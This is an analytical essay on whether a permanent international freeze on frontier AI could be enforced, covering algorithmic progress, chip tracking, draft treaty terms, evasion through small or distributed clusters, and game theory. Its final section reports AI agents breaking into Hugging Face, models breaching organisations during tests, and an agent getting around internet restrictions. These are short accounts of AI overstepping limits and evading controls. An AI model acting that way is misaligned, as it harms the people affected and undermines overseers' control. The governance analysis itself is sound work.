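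Plausible values of *g* range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. If extra compute helps only a little, it takes a lot of compute to match a year of better methods, so a small *k* produces a large *g*. The Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and a *g* of about 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20. Ho and colleagues don't know why the Llama 3.1 models differ, and the three families contain only twelve models in total. The calculation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the largest savings appear only in very large runs, a strict cap would lose its effect more slowly than these figures suggest.

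The central estimate is that capability rises by about 0.3 units a year even with compute held fixed. A compute cap that nobody lowered would therefore allow an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 about every two years.

The second study, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team identified models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model, then measured how fast the lowest compute used to reach each score fell. The median fall across scores was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was sixtyfold. The team expects a fall of about twentyfold in the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 200.

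The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI counts improvements in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step, and the 2024 paper does not. MIRI also measures catch-up progress, which is how fast an existing capability becomes cheaper to build. Catch-up tends to be faster than progress at the frontier because developers already know the goal is reachable and can copy published methods. Some of the apparent gain may be illusory, since newer models have had more chance to train on material resembling the tests. But Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agreed in an online discussion of the MIRI study that 3 is too low for catch-up progress.

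The right estimate for a freeze depends on where governments set the ceiling. If they set it below the best existing models, the higher estimates apply, because people trying to break through it would be catching up with models that already exist. If they set it above anything yet built, those people would have no finished example to copy. All of these estimates come from years when thousands of researchers worked freely with fast-growing budgets. A ban on their research would lower *g*, but nobody has measured by how much, and the figure of 1.3 in the table is only an assumption.

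### Cheaper chips

As chips get cheaper, more people could afford to break the cap. The cap formula stays the same because it counts operations, not money. *AI accelerating AI progress*, a set of slides that draws on figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year over a decade. At that rate, the same money buys about fourteen times as much computation after ten years.

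The two trends multiply. Take a training run that costs $100 million today. If methods improve threefold a year and chips get 1.3 times cheaper each year, the same result would cost about $120 in ten years. If a research ban holds the yearly improvement in methods, *g*, to 1.3 and chip prices keep falling at the same rate, the same result would cost about $500,000, which is beyond most individuals but within reach of a small company or a criminal group.

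Barnett made an early version of this argument in 2023. He started from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and concluded that people might eventually train human-level AI with only about 10²⁴ operations. (A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years.) This much computation cost around $1 million at the time. He added that even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware might cancel the increase within a decade. For progress in algorithms, he relied on a 2022 study of image recognition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives the study's rate of progress as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a *g* of about 2.5, which is cautious compared with the 2025 estimates.

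His figure of 10²⁴ is for what might one day be possible, and no known method comes close to it. But the brain shows that the minimum for human-level intelligence could be low.

### A draft agreement with falling limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for dealing with these trends. All four authors work at MIRI. In their draft treaty, the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts training, tracks chips and bans some research. A technical body runs the system from day to day, under an executive council that at first has only those two members. The treaty has no end date, but it is meant to last only until people can build superintelligence safely.

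The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would have to give written approval on site, after checking that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The 10²⁴ limit is lower than the compute used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose it partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

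That margin is smaller than it looks. The draft leaves groups of chips unmonitored if they are equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer. A group of that size would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is long enough to deter most people, but only about a week to perform 10²². Once methods are a hundred times as efficient, an unmonitored group could do in a week what the upper limit was supposed to prevent. Methods would reach that efficiency in about four years if *g* is 3 and about eighteen if it is 1.3.

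*Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous. But the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. If *g* were 3, the two governments would have to agree to cut the limit by two-thirds every year of the freeze, and a single long deadlock would let the ceiling rise.

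The technical body would test models from the permitted middle range to decide how far to lower the limits. If a model trained with 10²³ operations in 2035 did much better than one trained with the same amount in 2026, methods must have improved despite the ban. These tests would be useful for measuring progress that spreads openly or by accident, but they would probably miss a secret method, because a laboratory that had one would be unlikely to use it in a run whose code foreign inspectors read.

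### Finding the chips

These limits would fail if somebody could train a model on chips that inspectors don't know about. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

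Large data centres are easy to find. A single H100 draws about 700 watts, as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need the power supply of a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. Smaller sites leave fewer traces, so investigators have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and tips from informants. The table gives the timetable that Scher and colleagues propose.

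| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Registered by | How investigators would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, public reports |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring |
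| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mostly reports by owners, plus stings and informants |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | No reliable method |

This part of the plan would work best in its first years, because most of the world's AI chips are in a small number of very large facilities. Its main gap at the start is smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and investigators would have to find chips whose owners have practice hiding them.

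As training methods improve, a dangerous run needs fewer chips and moves down the table. A run that needs 10,000 chips today will need only 100 once training is a hundred times as efficient, and satellites can't help find so few. *Is a pause enforceable?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. Developers might also avoid large sites by spreading one run over many small ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that recent algorithms could make this possible at the scale of frontier models. The MIRI draft bans research into such methods and counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that the chips were connected.

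Hidden AI chips can become less of a problem for inspectors over time, because chips usually stay in service for only a few years. If every new chip goes straight from the factory into a monitored facility and nobody can replace the hidden stock, that stock will wear out or become obsolete.

### Checking what the chips do

Registered chips could still do forbidden work. They would mostly run existing models for customers, which the draft allows, and inspectors would need to tell this apart from training. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow connections can serve customers but can hardly train a large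 model.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification acknowledges that indirect methods of this kind are hard to defend against a determined cheat, especially as algorithms become more efficient and training becomes easier to distribute. A way to train over slow cables would defeat the cable rule everywhere at once. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* offers a guess that developers would need at least a year to get around the best quick measures, if they could do it at all, and says governments could use that time to build stronger controls into the chips. Scher and colleagues expect such controls to take two to five years to develop. Until then, they propose keeping inspectors on site or having the chips switched off.

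Chip controls are the one part of the plan that should become more effective over time. Once every working chip has a secure lock that reports its use or requires regular permission to run, inspectors will no longer have to rely on power bills to guess how chips are being used. Someone will still have to decide which computations the lock should allow, and new methods could make a dangerous computation look harmless.

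AI that does research is harder to deal with because it can work on better algorithms on permitted chips, without any large training run. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence this way. That is much less clear now. Chen and colleagues used automated researchers to correct misbehaviour, and these could test a training method with thousands of times less compute than the monitoring threshold. The same setup could search for training methods that need less compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if AI fully automates AI research, each software improvement could speed up the next and make limits on hardware irrelevant. A freeze that began now would have to control what existing models are used for, which the draft treats as a more invasive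 step that an earlier halt could have avoided.

### Restricting research

Because *g* matters so much, the draft also restricts research into improved training of general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Researchers could still work on particular applications such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis or climate modelling. The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision, and each country would have to set up an agency to penalise violations.

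To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they are employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This is conceivable at first because few people would need monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only some hundreds are critical to building frontier models. If several hundred well-known specialists went to work at one military site, foreign intelligence services would probably notice. The United States has controlled knowledge in a similar way since 1946, when it made information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, regardless of who discovers it.

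The same methods would probably miss three people with a good idea and a few ordinary computers. A ban on publishing would stop most incremental progress, which depends on thousands of people building on each other's results, but a single idea can matter a great deal. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If a ban had held progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, one discovery of that size would bring seven and a half years of progress at once. There might be no warning, because a secret discovery would not show up in any published trend.

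Over decades the list of people to watch would go out of date. The original specialists would retire, and if nobody was allowed to train large models, their practical skill might be lost, which would help the ban. But the basic ideas are already in textbooks and in the heads of millions of people, and neighbouring fields such as statistics and neuroscience would keep producing results that somebody could apply to AI.

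The ban would also conflict with alignment research, because studying how a trained network works teaches people something about how to build better ones. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that people would understand networks well enough to build much more efficient AI long before they understood them well enough to align it. If so, the research that might make it safe to end the freeze would also make the freeze harder to maintain. Regulators could require alignment researchers to keep some results secret, but this would slow their research, since they too depend on each other's results.

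### Inspection and enforcement

When intelligence services or informants suspect a hidden project, a country could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site before then. Each country would have to accept up to twenty such inspections a year. Informants and their families would receive asylum and protection from retaliation. These protections could be one of the more durable parts of the plan, because any large secret project needs many staff, and some of them may fear what they are building.

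The draft has a serious weakness because a challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Read literally, this rule lets each of the two countries most able to build superintelligence block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still watch the other with spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious, but suspicion is a poor basis for a treaty that has to last for generations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its inspections, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

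If a violation is confirmed, members can respond with sanctions, visa bans, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on the chips. A country that wants to leave must first give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters. Members may still target it after it leaves if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea is a precedent against their proposal, since it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

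Enforcement also has to work within the breakout time, the interval between a country's decision to break the treaty and its success. Because the treaty leaves the chips in existence, a government that seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours and reach 10²⁶ in twelve days. Building a superintelligence would presumably take longer and involve many failed attempts, but better methods shorten that time as well. An enforcement procedure that can stop a two-year violation may therefore be too slow to stop one that takes two weeks.

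### Unused chips and unused ideas

During a halt, the world can accumulate chips that nobody is allowed to use for training and ideas that nobody is allowed to try at full scale. AI policy researchers call this stock an overhang. The larger it is, the further capability could jump once somebody is free to use it.

The model of Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much capability could build up under a cap on training. If governments capped training for ten years but left research alone, better methods would add 0.3 units of capability a year at the same level of compute, or about 3 units in total. That is more than five times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and the first developer to use all the new methods could make the jump in a single training run. If a research ban also held *g* to 1.3, the same formula gives about 0.44 units over the decade, roughly four-fifths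 of the difference between those two models. A straight line extended that far beyond the data is unreliable, but a halt on training alone clearly leaves room for a much larger jump than one that also slows research.

The jump would also be larger because factories would keep making chips to run permitted models, and most of those chips could train new models too. Before the halt, developers increased the compute in their largest training runs about fourfold a year, mainly by spending more. After ten years without large runs, a company could skip the intermediate sizes and use all its chips in a single run.

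This makes the end of a halt dangerous even if everybody agrees to it, because a sudden jump would leave no room for the iteration that Leike and Garriga-Alonso favour. Carlsmith counts overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, because the progress built up during a halt could hurt a civilisation that has had no chance to adapt to it. Governments could instead raise the cap in small steps and study the models at each level, but they would need to keep every control in place throughout, just when companies had most to gain by exceeding the cap. Barnett, who expected governments to extend a halt by default, thought the wish to avoid this jump would give them a further reason to extend it, even though each extension would make the eventual jump larger.

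A large overhang also makes breaking the ban more tempting and more dangerous. A cheat in the first year gains a model slightly better than everyone else's, but by the thirtieth year one successful run might put the cheat decades ahead, with a model unlike any that rivals have built or alignment researchers have studied. Other governments would have little time to react and, knowing this, might attack a suspected site on weaker evidence. Inspectors therefore have to be most reliable late in the freeze, when small runs have made their work hardest.

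### Limiting chips and factories

Defenders of a freeze can reply that an overhang of chips is avoidable, because governments can limit production as well as use. For now, the supply chain makes this unusually easy. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the specialised memory. Carlsmith, who doubts that permanent restraint is wise, agrees that this supply chain gives governments significant leverage.

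The MIRI draft would have inspectors track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and would halt production wherever they cannot do so. It denies chips and chip-making machines to countries outside the treaty. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that factories replace worn-out ones without building up a reserve. Because the draft bans research into better chips as well, prices would fall more slowly or stop falling.

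A stricter version would destroy existing chips and close the factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that wanted to break the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, giving others ample time to notice and intervene. They rejected the stricter version because it would also end most of the benefits of current AI, and because they think monitoring will be enough. That is a reasonable choice for a halt meant to last a few decades. The case for closing factories is stronger if the halt is permanent, since a country would only need to break out once.

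Even so, limits on chips can't compensate indefinitely for better methods. They work because training a dangerous model takes far more computing power than ordinary people own. That would no longer be true after fifty years, even if algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.3 a year. Controlling AI chips would then be useless unless governments also controlled games consoles and personal computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and think it would be wrong to try. Their plan therefore depends on nearly stopping progress in algorithms, or on superintelligence needing more computing power than small machines have.

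Some of the strongest supporters of a ban accept that it cannot last forever. The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says a monitoring regime could not be permanent, because researchers would probably find much cheaper methods eventually or somebody would get around the ban. The site guesses that holding AI at its present level for good would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities".

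## The political order a permanent freeze would need

If training methods keep improving, the enforcers of a freeze will eventually have to control ordinary computers, which means monitoring the people who use them. In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, Barnett gave a four-step argument that this would probably require a world government.

1. A country that broke the ban and built advanced AI could become enormously rich, because AI could do the work of people. Barnett thought such a country might be richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.
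2. Independent countries tend to abandon agreements when breaking them pays well. Most governments would benefit from a high minimum tax on capital, yet tax havens have survived repeated attempts to abolish them, because each haven attracts the money that other countries lose.
3. Training gets cheaper every year, so small groups will eventually be able to break the ban too.
4. A ban lasting more than a few decades therefore needs an authority that can overrule any country and monitor what people do with their computers.

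Barnett thought a permanent freeze would plausibly mean a global police state, and that creating one might require war with countries that refused to join. He admitted that this conclusion depends on how well humanity can coordinate, which is hard to know. He also expected the damage from such a regime to outlast the ban. East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification, and people who had lived under a global police state for generations might stay distrustful long after it ended.

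The comparison with tax havens overstates the temptation to cheat in one way. A tax haven can count on its profits, whereas a country that builds superintelligence while alignment is unsolved may not survive to benefit. But a government could also cheat on a smaller scale. If the capability ceiling is well below the dangerous level, a system slightly above the ceiling would be profitable and probably harmless. Every country would then have a reason to exceed the ceiling by a little, and enough small violations would bring the world to the dangerous level.

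### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), made a more general argument that applies to any sufficiently dangerous invention. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

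- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes;
- countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake;
- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

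Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead make one from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a bomb whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000 bombers, so governments would have to catch them before they acted.

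*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues, among other objections, that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection is reasonable for bombs and germs but much weaker for superintelligence. Someone who builds an unaligned superintelligence may only want to get rich or cure a disease, and may sincerely believe that the safeguards will work. Such people are far more common than people who want to destroy civilisation.

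Persuasion alone would probably not remove the danger. Bostrom points out that halving the number of people willing to misuse a technology might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how few it takes to cause a disaster. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one and 100,000, halving the number of willing people lowers the chance that there are enough of them by log₁₀(2)/5, or about 6 percentage points. A strong taboo against AI research would have the same limitation once a single small group could build a superintelligence.

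Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and effective global governance. A freeze on AI is an example of the first. He thinks holding back particularly dangerous research can be sensible, but mainly to gain time. Once small groups can develop the technology, holding it back also requires preventive policing. It then requires global governance too, because a single country that refused to police its citizens would endanger all the others.

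In an extreme version of such policing that he describes, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. This would still be possible under a freeze at the level of 2026, since AI can already analyse sound and video. But the system might miss a forbidden training run, which looks much like other programming work.

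Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question. He does not recommend building this system or judge whether the protection would be worth the dangers. Surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. His argument supports only the power to stop actions that a very large majority strongly opposes, and secret AI research might not stay in that category. After fifty years without a disaster, many people could see the researchers as harmless, or even admire them.

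### Would governments give up the ban first?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI governance, replied to Barnett that people and states would almost certainly rather abandon a pause than accept totalitarian rule, so campaigning for a pause would add little to the risk of tyranny. The blogger Scott Alexander argued similarly in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his review of the debate, that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work. Many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expected that support to disappear once the ban affected their laptops and games consoles.

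Barnett answered that totalitarian government is not a remote possibility, since about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. He added that his argument counts against an indefinite pause whether or not people accept the necessary controls, because the pause would fail without them and the controls themselves would do terrible harm.

Stein-Perlman's reply is a good defence of attempting a temporary pause, but it offers little support for a permanent freeze. It implies that most attempts would end before they became tyrannical, and so would not be permanent. The few that lasted would be more likely than the rest to have rulers willing to enforce them.

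Some bans last without a police state. Alexander notes that Californians of a century ago would have been astonished to learn that regulation could nearly stop the building of houses there. Planning rules and objections from neighbours were enough. However, housing is easier to restrict than AI, because nobody can build a house in secret and an illegal house in one state doesn't endanger people in another.

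The policy researcher David Manheim objected that Barnett had misunderstood what supporters of a pause want. Manheim favours a moratorium that leads to permanent restrictions on dangerous systems. Research would continue, and regulators would approve particular kinds of AI once experts had shown they were safe. He compares this to banning nuclear explosions while allowing the laboratory work that makes better power stations possible.

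Such rules would be easier to sustain than a total halt, because people could use the approved systems and so have less reason to cheat. But if alignment is never solved, regulators following Manheim's standard will never approve a superintelligence, and the rules will amount to a permanent ban. Governments would still have to stop people from building one without approval, and so would face the enforcement problem Barnett describes.

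### If every government understood the danger

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government that understood the danger would want to join the treaty and help enforce it, because its leaders and their families would die if anyone built a superintelligence. They note that even North Korea, which acquired nuclear weapons in defiance of the rest of the world, has not used them. If one leader still failed to understand the danger, they argue, the great powers could threaten force and, as a last resort, use it. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

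This is persuasive if building superintelligence is nearly certain to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. They concede that a reckless state might take the gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Dalrymple's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is close to that 5 per cent. Governments can't conclude that disaster is certain just because alignment is unsolved, so even well-informed leaders could reasonably disagree about whether the gamble is worth taking.

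The history of nuclear weapons also supports the argument only partly, because understanding the danger was enough to prevent a large nuclear war but not to make the superpowers give up their weapons. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* counts it a success that humanity has avoided such a war for eighty years. Bostrom draws a less hopeful lesson from the same period. Both superpowers understood that they could be annihilated, and disarming could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars, yet they agreed only to limited reductions.

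### Restraint as a stag hunt

Carlsmith uses a simple example to show when two rival countries would both choose restraint. If your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. If your rival does, it is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10 per cent.

The decision also depends on how good the world would be if humanity survived. Suppose survival is worth 100 if your country leads, 50 if your rival leads, and 75 if neither country rushed, while extinction is worth 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first. These values are invented, but the extinction risks are Carlsmith's. The table shows the expected value of each outcome for your country.

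| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
| **You rush** | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | ½ × 50 + ½ × 20 = 35 |

A country does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back (67.5 versus 50), and by rushing if it expects its rival to rush (35 versus 20). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course on its own. Carlsmith warns that expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. A government that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race, which gives the rival a reason to race too.

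With these values, your country should hold back if it sees at least a 46 per cent chance that its rival will. Restraint is harder to sustain with more countries. If any one of ten rivals could start the race, and they decide independently, each must be about 93 per cent likely to hold back for there to be a 46 per cent chance that they all do.

Restraint also breaks down if governments think the risk is lower. Suppose each government believes that its own system would carry a 20 per cent risk and its rival's a 30 per cent risk. Rushing while the rival holds back is now worth 80, and each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both rush and each get 57.5, although mutual restraint would have given each of them 67.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the countries can escape it only if something such as an enforceable treaty changes the incentives.

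In this example, rushing past a restrained rival becomes attractive once a government puts the risk from its own system below 32.5 per cent. The estimates from Dalrymple, Greenblatt and Amodei are all lower, though none is an estimate of the risk from a reckless race. Carlsmith adds that a government might not even want an agreement if it didn't believe in the danger at all.

A permanent freeze is harder to keep stable than a pause. In Carlsmith's example, countries that go slowly instead of rushing can still hope to build superintelligence safely later. Under a permanent freeze they never get it, so the value of 75 given to going slowly has to apply to a world without superintelligence. A government that values that world at less than about 56 does better by rushing, even at a 50 per cent risk of extinction. Someone who expects superintelligence to end disease and poverty might well rate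 the frozen world that low. Two countries could therefore have good reason to keep a ten-year pause but lose that reason once they realised the pause would never end.

### Coalitions, coercion and sabotage

Several arrangements fall between a voluntary treaty and a world government. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China cooperate to restrain everyone else. In 2024 Amodei proposed an alliance of democracies that would use rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a common system for governing AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that countries could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any dangerous project. Carlsmith, who discusses all three, thinks sabotage has the advantage of growing out of existing rivalries. It also needs no central authority. But he considers it dangerously unstable because it stops working once a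 country learns to protect its projects.

An alliance strong enough to coerce everyone else could enforce a freeze for a time without governing the world. To make the freeze permanent, its members would have to keep agreeing for generations. Carlsmith doubts that restraint can last for decades, since many actors could develop AI and a new leader can withdraw a country from an agreement. A permanent freeze would have to survive dozens of elections in each democracy.

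Nora Belrose, an AI researcher whose objections *Pause For Thought* reproduces, predicted that countries outside the alliance would use a pause to catch up and would attract the researchers who cared least about safety. She expected hostility between the two groups, and thought the alliance would be tempted to go to war before the outsiders got too far ahead. Inside the alliance, whether to lift the pause would become a political dispute that had little to do with the state of safety research.

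This last prediction matters for a permanent freeze because political parties could fight over the ban long after people had forgotten the technical arguments for it. That fight might preserve the freeze as easily as end it. Barnett suggests that people who had lived under a ban for centuries might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable.

### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that lasted

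Governments and scientists have halted dangerous or controversial technologies before. Barnett lists several cases, and the outcomes differ a great deal.

| Moratorium | What happened | What helped to end or preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms), 1974 | Scientists ended it in 1975 | They agreed on safety precautions |
| Gain-of-function research (making viruses more dangerous to study them), US funding, 2014 | The government lifted it in 2017 | Officials could review each project |
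| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1958 | Broke down in 1961, then became a treaty in 1963 | Tests were easy to detect, and underground tests stayed legal |
| Human cloning, from the 1990s | Many countries still ban it | Little profit and widespread disgust |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | A three-month halt led to a phase-out, completed in 2023 | Reactors are visible, and there were other sources of electricity |

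The genetic moratoria ended when scientists and officials agreed on precautions they trusted. If alignment stays unsolved, nobody will have comparable precautions for superintelligence, so a halt could easily continue by default. This happened quickly in Germany, where a three-month suspension after the Fukushima accident became part of a much longer campaign to close every reactor.

The bans that lasted were easier to keep than a ban on AI would be. The nuclear powers gave up atmospheric tests but could continue testing underground, so they lost little military advantage. Germany closed its nuclear plants but could import electricity or generate it in other ways. Manheim cites the successful ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but manufacturers had substitutes for them. Tool AI, which leaves decisions to people, might be a partial substitute for more autonomous systems,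 but superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

Human cloning is probably the best precedent, because it doesn't take a superpower's resources and the ban depends heavily on moral disapproval. Barnett thinks AI differs in several ways. He estimates that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, and the benefits would take years to arrive. A developer trains an AI once and can then copy it cheaply, and the profits could be vastly larger. AI also runs on chips that people use for games and other harmless purposes, and few people find chatbots disgusting.

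Secrecy makes the difference larger. Instruments in other countries can detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion, and a cloned child is hard to hide forever. A small training run late in a freeze might leave no trace until somebody used the finished model. The earlier bans could also survive exceptions, while a freeze on superintelligence might not survive even one. France and China never joined the 1963 treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward, which spread fallout but didn't destroy the treaty.

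### A ban as a way to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) treats a ban as one of four ways humanity might survive advanced AI. The others are that science never produces extremely powerful systems, that such systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, and that people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to do so. The paper's timescale is a few thousand years, so the ban has to last that long. If the chance of failure were the same every year, it would have to be below about 0.07 per cent for the ban to have even odds of lasting a thousand years.

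Cappelen and colleagues consider bans of increasing severity. Governments could permit existing systems and forbid stronger ones, but the boundary would be unclear. They could instead forbid all machine learning, or even outlaw programming languages. A stricter ban is easier to define but takes away far more of the technology people use every day, so it needs much broader support.

They see three obstacles to any such ban. People don't agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, companies and governments are strongly tempted to develop it, and each developer takes risks that fall on everyone. The longer societies depend on AI, the harder it becomes to stop.

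Humanity could overcome these obstacles by thinking the matter through, as it did when it abolished chattel slavery. Leaders might also ban more powerful AI because it threatens their own position. A freeze that began this way could be very durable, but it would protect the rulers' power as much as anyone's safety. Cappelen and colleagues also consider that future AI systems might persuade people to stop, perhaps to avoid being replaced.

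They think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban. A small accident is likely but changes few minds, while a very large one might persuade everybody but is less likely and could itself be catastrophic. People must also see clearly that AI caused the accident and that developers could not have prevented it with a small correction. Even then a ban may not follow, since governments have not banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year. Some disasters did turn people against a technology, as the *Hindenburg* fire did with airships, but none of these reactions has been tested over anything like a thousand years.

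Cappelen and colleagues also calculate how much a ban could matter. In one of their examples, science has a 10 per cent chance of stopping powerful AI, a ban has a 20 per cent chance if science doesn't, alignment has a 50 per cent chance if both fail, and detection has a 40 per cent chance if everything else fails. The probability of disaster is the product of the four chances of failure:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22 per cent.

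If alignment is impossible, the chance that it fails rises from 0.5 to 1, which doubles the probability of disaster to about 43 per cent. A ban that was certain to hold would reduce that probability to zero in either case, so a ban is worth more if alignment is impossible. But it would be no easier to achieve, and the probabilities are illustrative, so they can't show whether a ban is likely to work.

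### The restraint of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in partly fit the description of an accident that might lead to a ban, since AI agents had plainly carried it out. OpenAI treated the fault as one it could fix. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after finding that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. In late September OpenAI again halted most work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

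Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, went further. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He sought a delay of an extra year or two. Altman agreed that companies should pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Restraint can spread this way in a stag hunt, when one player visibly commits and another follows. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and one large competitor's refusal to slow down puts pressure on all the others.

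Governments were more cautious. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for handling AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. Four days later President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI.

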